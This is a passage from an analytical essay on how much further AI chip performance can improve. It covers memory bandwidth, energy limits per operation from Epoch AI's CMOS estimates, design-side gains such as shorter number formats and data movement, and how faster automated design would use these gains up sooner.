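Larger increases in bandwidth depend on new ways of making or stacking memory. For HBM4, the latest generation, Samsung switched the base die to a logic process, the kind used to make processors. SemiAnalysis reports that this allowed higher speeds and lower power use. HBM4 also has twice as many data pins as its predecessor.

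Stacking memory directly above or below the processor would shorten the wires between them and leave room for many more. Davies and colleagues assume that such a chip could read 30 trillion bytes per second, compared with 4 trillion for a current one, but would have 36 GB of memory instead of 96 GB. Knight (2026) reports in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* that the startup d-Matrix has designed an inference chip of this kind, called Raptor. The main difficulty is heat, which Ma and Patterson suggest reducing by running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage. This sacrifices little performance when memory is the bottleneck.

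High-bandwidth flash would stack flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and be read equally fast. But flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to begin a read, so it would suit weights, which don't change while a model runs, better than a cache that changes with every token. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) found large potential gains in throughput from systems that both read from and write to flash, but only if flash matched HBM's reading speed and lasted through far more writes than it does now.

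Even very fast memory would have limited value by itself. Davies and colleagues found that quadrupling memory bandwidth let a large model generate text about three times as fast for each user. Further increases helped less and less, because communication between chips took up more of the remaining time.

### How much energy an operation must use

Energy sets a more distant limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated for Epoch AI how efficient conventional chips could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

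*E* = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, *Q* is the energy of each switch, and *V* is the supply voltage. *L* is the length of wire charged per switch, and *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre, which is the charge needed to raise the voltage of one metre of wire by one volt.

| Quantity | Range at the limit, for 4-bit operations | Who mainly controls it |
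|---|---|---|
| *N*, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | Designers |
| *Q*, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Process engineers |
| *L*, wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Mostly process engineers |
| *C*, capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Process engineers |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Both |

Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number's length in bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

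One standard deviation in this estimate is a factor of about five, so the room left could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. NVIDIA's newer B300 performs about 1.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, which reduces the central estimate to roughly 140-fold.

Two assumptions behind the 207-fold figure matter especially for AI chips. It holds the number format fixed, so any gain from shorter numbers would be additional. It also counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units, which leaves out reads from off-chip memory. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading a 16-bit number from off-chip memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times the 0.15 picojoules they list for a 16-bit operation. A chip that reads from memory as often as the one in the 70-billion-parameter example couldn't come close to the limit.

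A different kind of chip might go further. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times their figure for current chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit. But reaching or exceeding the limit would require new kinds of devices, so we can infer little from it about what a chip architect can achieve with today's transistors.

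### How much of the 200-fold improvement is open to design

Designers mainly control *N*, the number of switches per operation. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz. Multiplying these and dividing by the chip's 16-bit throughput gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues take 10% as the typical share of transistors that switch in a clock cycle, which gives 14,800 switches per operation. Dividing by 16 to convert to 4-bit operations gives about 925.

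The middle of Ho and colleagues' range for *N* is 300, so reaching it would improve efficiency about threefold. Comparing the H100 with a bare multiplier gives a more optimistic figure. If a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, it uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplier alone would need. The extra transistors handle control and other tasks, and a real chip would still need some of them.

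Design alone therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 3 to 10 out of the 207. The remaining factor of 20 to 70 has to come from smaller transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages, which depend mostly on process engineers.

NVIDIA's 5 nm test chip suggests a factor of this size is realistic. Dally reports that it performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The H100, which uses the same class of process, performs the equivalent of about 23 trillion if energy scales with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, the test chip was about four times as efficient.

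The test chip had some advantages that a product would lack. Half of its inputs were zero, it covered only 0.153 mm², and it achieved the figure at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range. Its clock speed ranged from 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz, and it was presumably near the slow end at that voltage. A full-sized chip running that slowly would need about 12 times as much silicon to match the throughput of one running at top speed. Designers can therefore save energy by using more silicon, but this does not help a company that is short of chips.

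### Multiplying what remains

The energy estimate is a weak guide to speed, and it leaves out shorter number formats. Multiplying the gains available from each kind of design change gives another estimate of the room left. The table starts from a current chip running a model with 4-bit weights.

| Source of improvement | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 1.5× | 4× |
| Less instruction overhead | 1× | 1.1× |
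| Sparsity | 1× | 2× |
| Less data movement | 1.4× | 3× |
| Product | 2.1× | 26× |

For shorter numbers, the low figure assumes 2-bit weights on a chip that spends two-thirds of its time reading them. The high figure assumes 1-bit weights on a chip that spends all its time reading them. Arithmetic, which also involves activations, would gain less.

Dally said in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that instruction overhead was down to 11% on the GPUs NVIDIA now ships, so very little is left to remove.

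The low figure for **sparsity** assumes that developers keep finding it too damaging to accuracy, and the high figure is the full peak gain from skipping half the multiplications.

**Data movement.** The low figure is close to the 43% NVIDIA gained from a better dataflow and falls within Tschand and colleagues' range of 31–56%. The high figure is near the bottom of the range from their mathematical model.

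Multiplying the high estimates gives too large a total because some of these gains overlap. Sparsity and shorter numbers overlap most clearly. Four 2-bit weights take 8 bits. In the 2:4 format, the chip stores two weights and two 2-bit labels, which also take 8 bits, so sparsity saves no memory. With 1-bit weights, the sparse version takes 6 bits instead of 4. Leaving out sparsity reduces the high total from 26 to about 13.

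Shorter numbers also overlap with better data movement. Suppose a chip spends two-thirds of its time reading weights. Switching from 4-bit to 1-bit weights would make it twice as fast:

1 / (⅓ + ⅔ × ¼) = 2

If a perfect dataflow then removed the remaining reads, the chip would be three times as fast as at the start. The dataflow would have added only 1.5×, compared with 3× if the weights had not been shortened first. Even 13 is therefore optimistic for most workloads.

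Dally's forecast falls within this range. In 2024, he expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement together. In Singapore, he said that some of the easy gains were gone but that there was "still room for a bunch of doublings". His view is informative because he has seen NVIDIA's unreleased designs, but he also has a reason to be optimistic in public.

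Some ideas could add to the total. Logarithmic numbers store only a sign and a fractional exponent, so a chip can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. Dally gives their worst rounding error as 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format of the same length. Adding them is harder because it involves a resource-intensive conversion, but a chip can postpone that step until it has summed thousands of products. Chips with a model's weights built in, such as Taalas's, avoid reading weights and could exceed the high estimate, but each can run only one model.

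### Faster progress uses up the room sooner

Automated researchers could find these improvements faster, but they would not make the total any larger. If each generation of chips doubles performance through design, the time until the gains run out is

time = cycle length × log₂(remaining gain)

A remaining design-side gain of 10× is about 3.3 doublings. If each chip generation doubles performance, that gain would be used up in about 60 months at the typical 18 months per generation, or in about 24 months if AI shortens the cycle to 7.2 months.

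| Remaining gain | Doublings | 18-month cycle | 7.2-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (low estimate) | 1.1 | 19 months | 8 months |
| 10× (Dally's forecast) | 3.3 | 60 months | 24 months |
| 13× (high, without sparsity) | 3.7 | 67 months | 27 months |
| 26× (high, ignoring overlaps) | 4.7 | 85 months | 34 months |

How long design-side gains can continue depends only weakly on how much gain remains, because doubling that amount adds just one generation, or 7.2 months on the faster cycle. Even on the highest estimate, design-side gains at this pace would last less than three years.

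The assumption that design alone doubles performance every generation matters more. If better transistors and memory supply half of each doubling, design has to provide only a factor of 1.4 per generation. A remaining 10× gain from design would then last 120 months on the slower cycle and 48 months on the faster one. Progress would also be unlikely to stop suddenly, since later generations would probably bring smaller gains.

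Faster design would also widen the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. If arithmetic became 10 times as fast in 24 months while bandwidth kept doubling every 3.4 years, bandwidth would rise only 1.5-fold. A GPU that now needs 758 operations per byte to reach its peak speed would have a successor that needs about 5,000. Few workloads could use such a chip fully, so designers would probably have to shift effort to data movement long before they ran out of ways to speed up arithmetic.

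### New models could open new gains

The estimates above assume that AI models keep roughly their present form. If developers change the models, new design improvements may become possible. Designers added tensor cores, for example, to handle a new kind of workload, since the GPUs of 2012 were built for graphics and scientific computing.

Attention is a recent example. In the original transformer, the cache grows with every token, so the cache for a long conversation can't fit in a small on-chip memory. Newer models use layers that read a fixed amount of data however long the conversation gets. Nemotron 3 Ultra keeps the older kind of attention in only 12 of its 108 layers, and Gemma 4 31B in 10 of 60. The newer layers can run on chips with fast on-chip memory, which made Tschand and colleagues' way of splitting the work possible. The advantage of this split over GPUs alone grew from 12–51%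 with 32,000 tokens of context to 53–71% with a million.

Model changes can also save work directly. Dally expected a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models, at least as much as he expected from hardware. Davies and colleagues concluded that better hardware alone would not be enough to reach 10,000 tokens per second for one user, which would take smaller models, shorter contexts or other new algorithms. These are mostly software gains that would arrive without new chip designs, so only the extra benefit from adapting the hardware counts as a design-side gain.

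New models can also make the hardware problem harder. Ma and Patterson note that mixture-of-experts models and long chains of reasoning both increased the demand for memory.

Faster tensor cores would again speed up text generation if developers widely adopted diffusion language models, which produce a whole block of text at once and refine it over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Ma and Patterson say this approach increases only the demand for arithmetic, which they consider relatively easy to supply. Diffusion models would not change the energy limits on each operation or the difficulty of using fewer than 4 bits.
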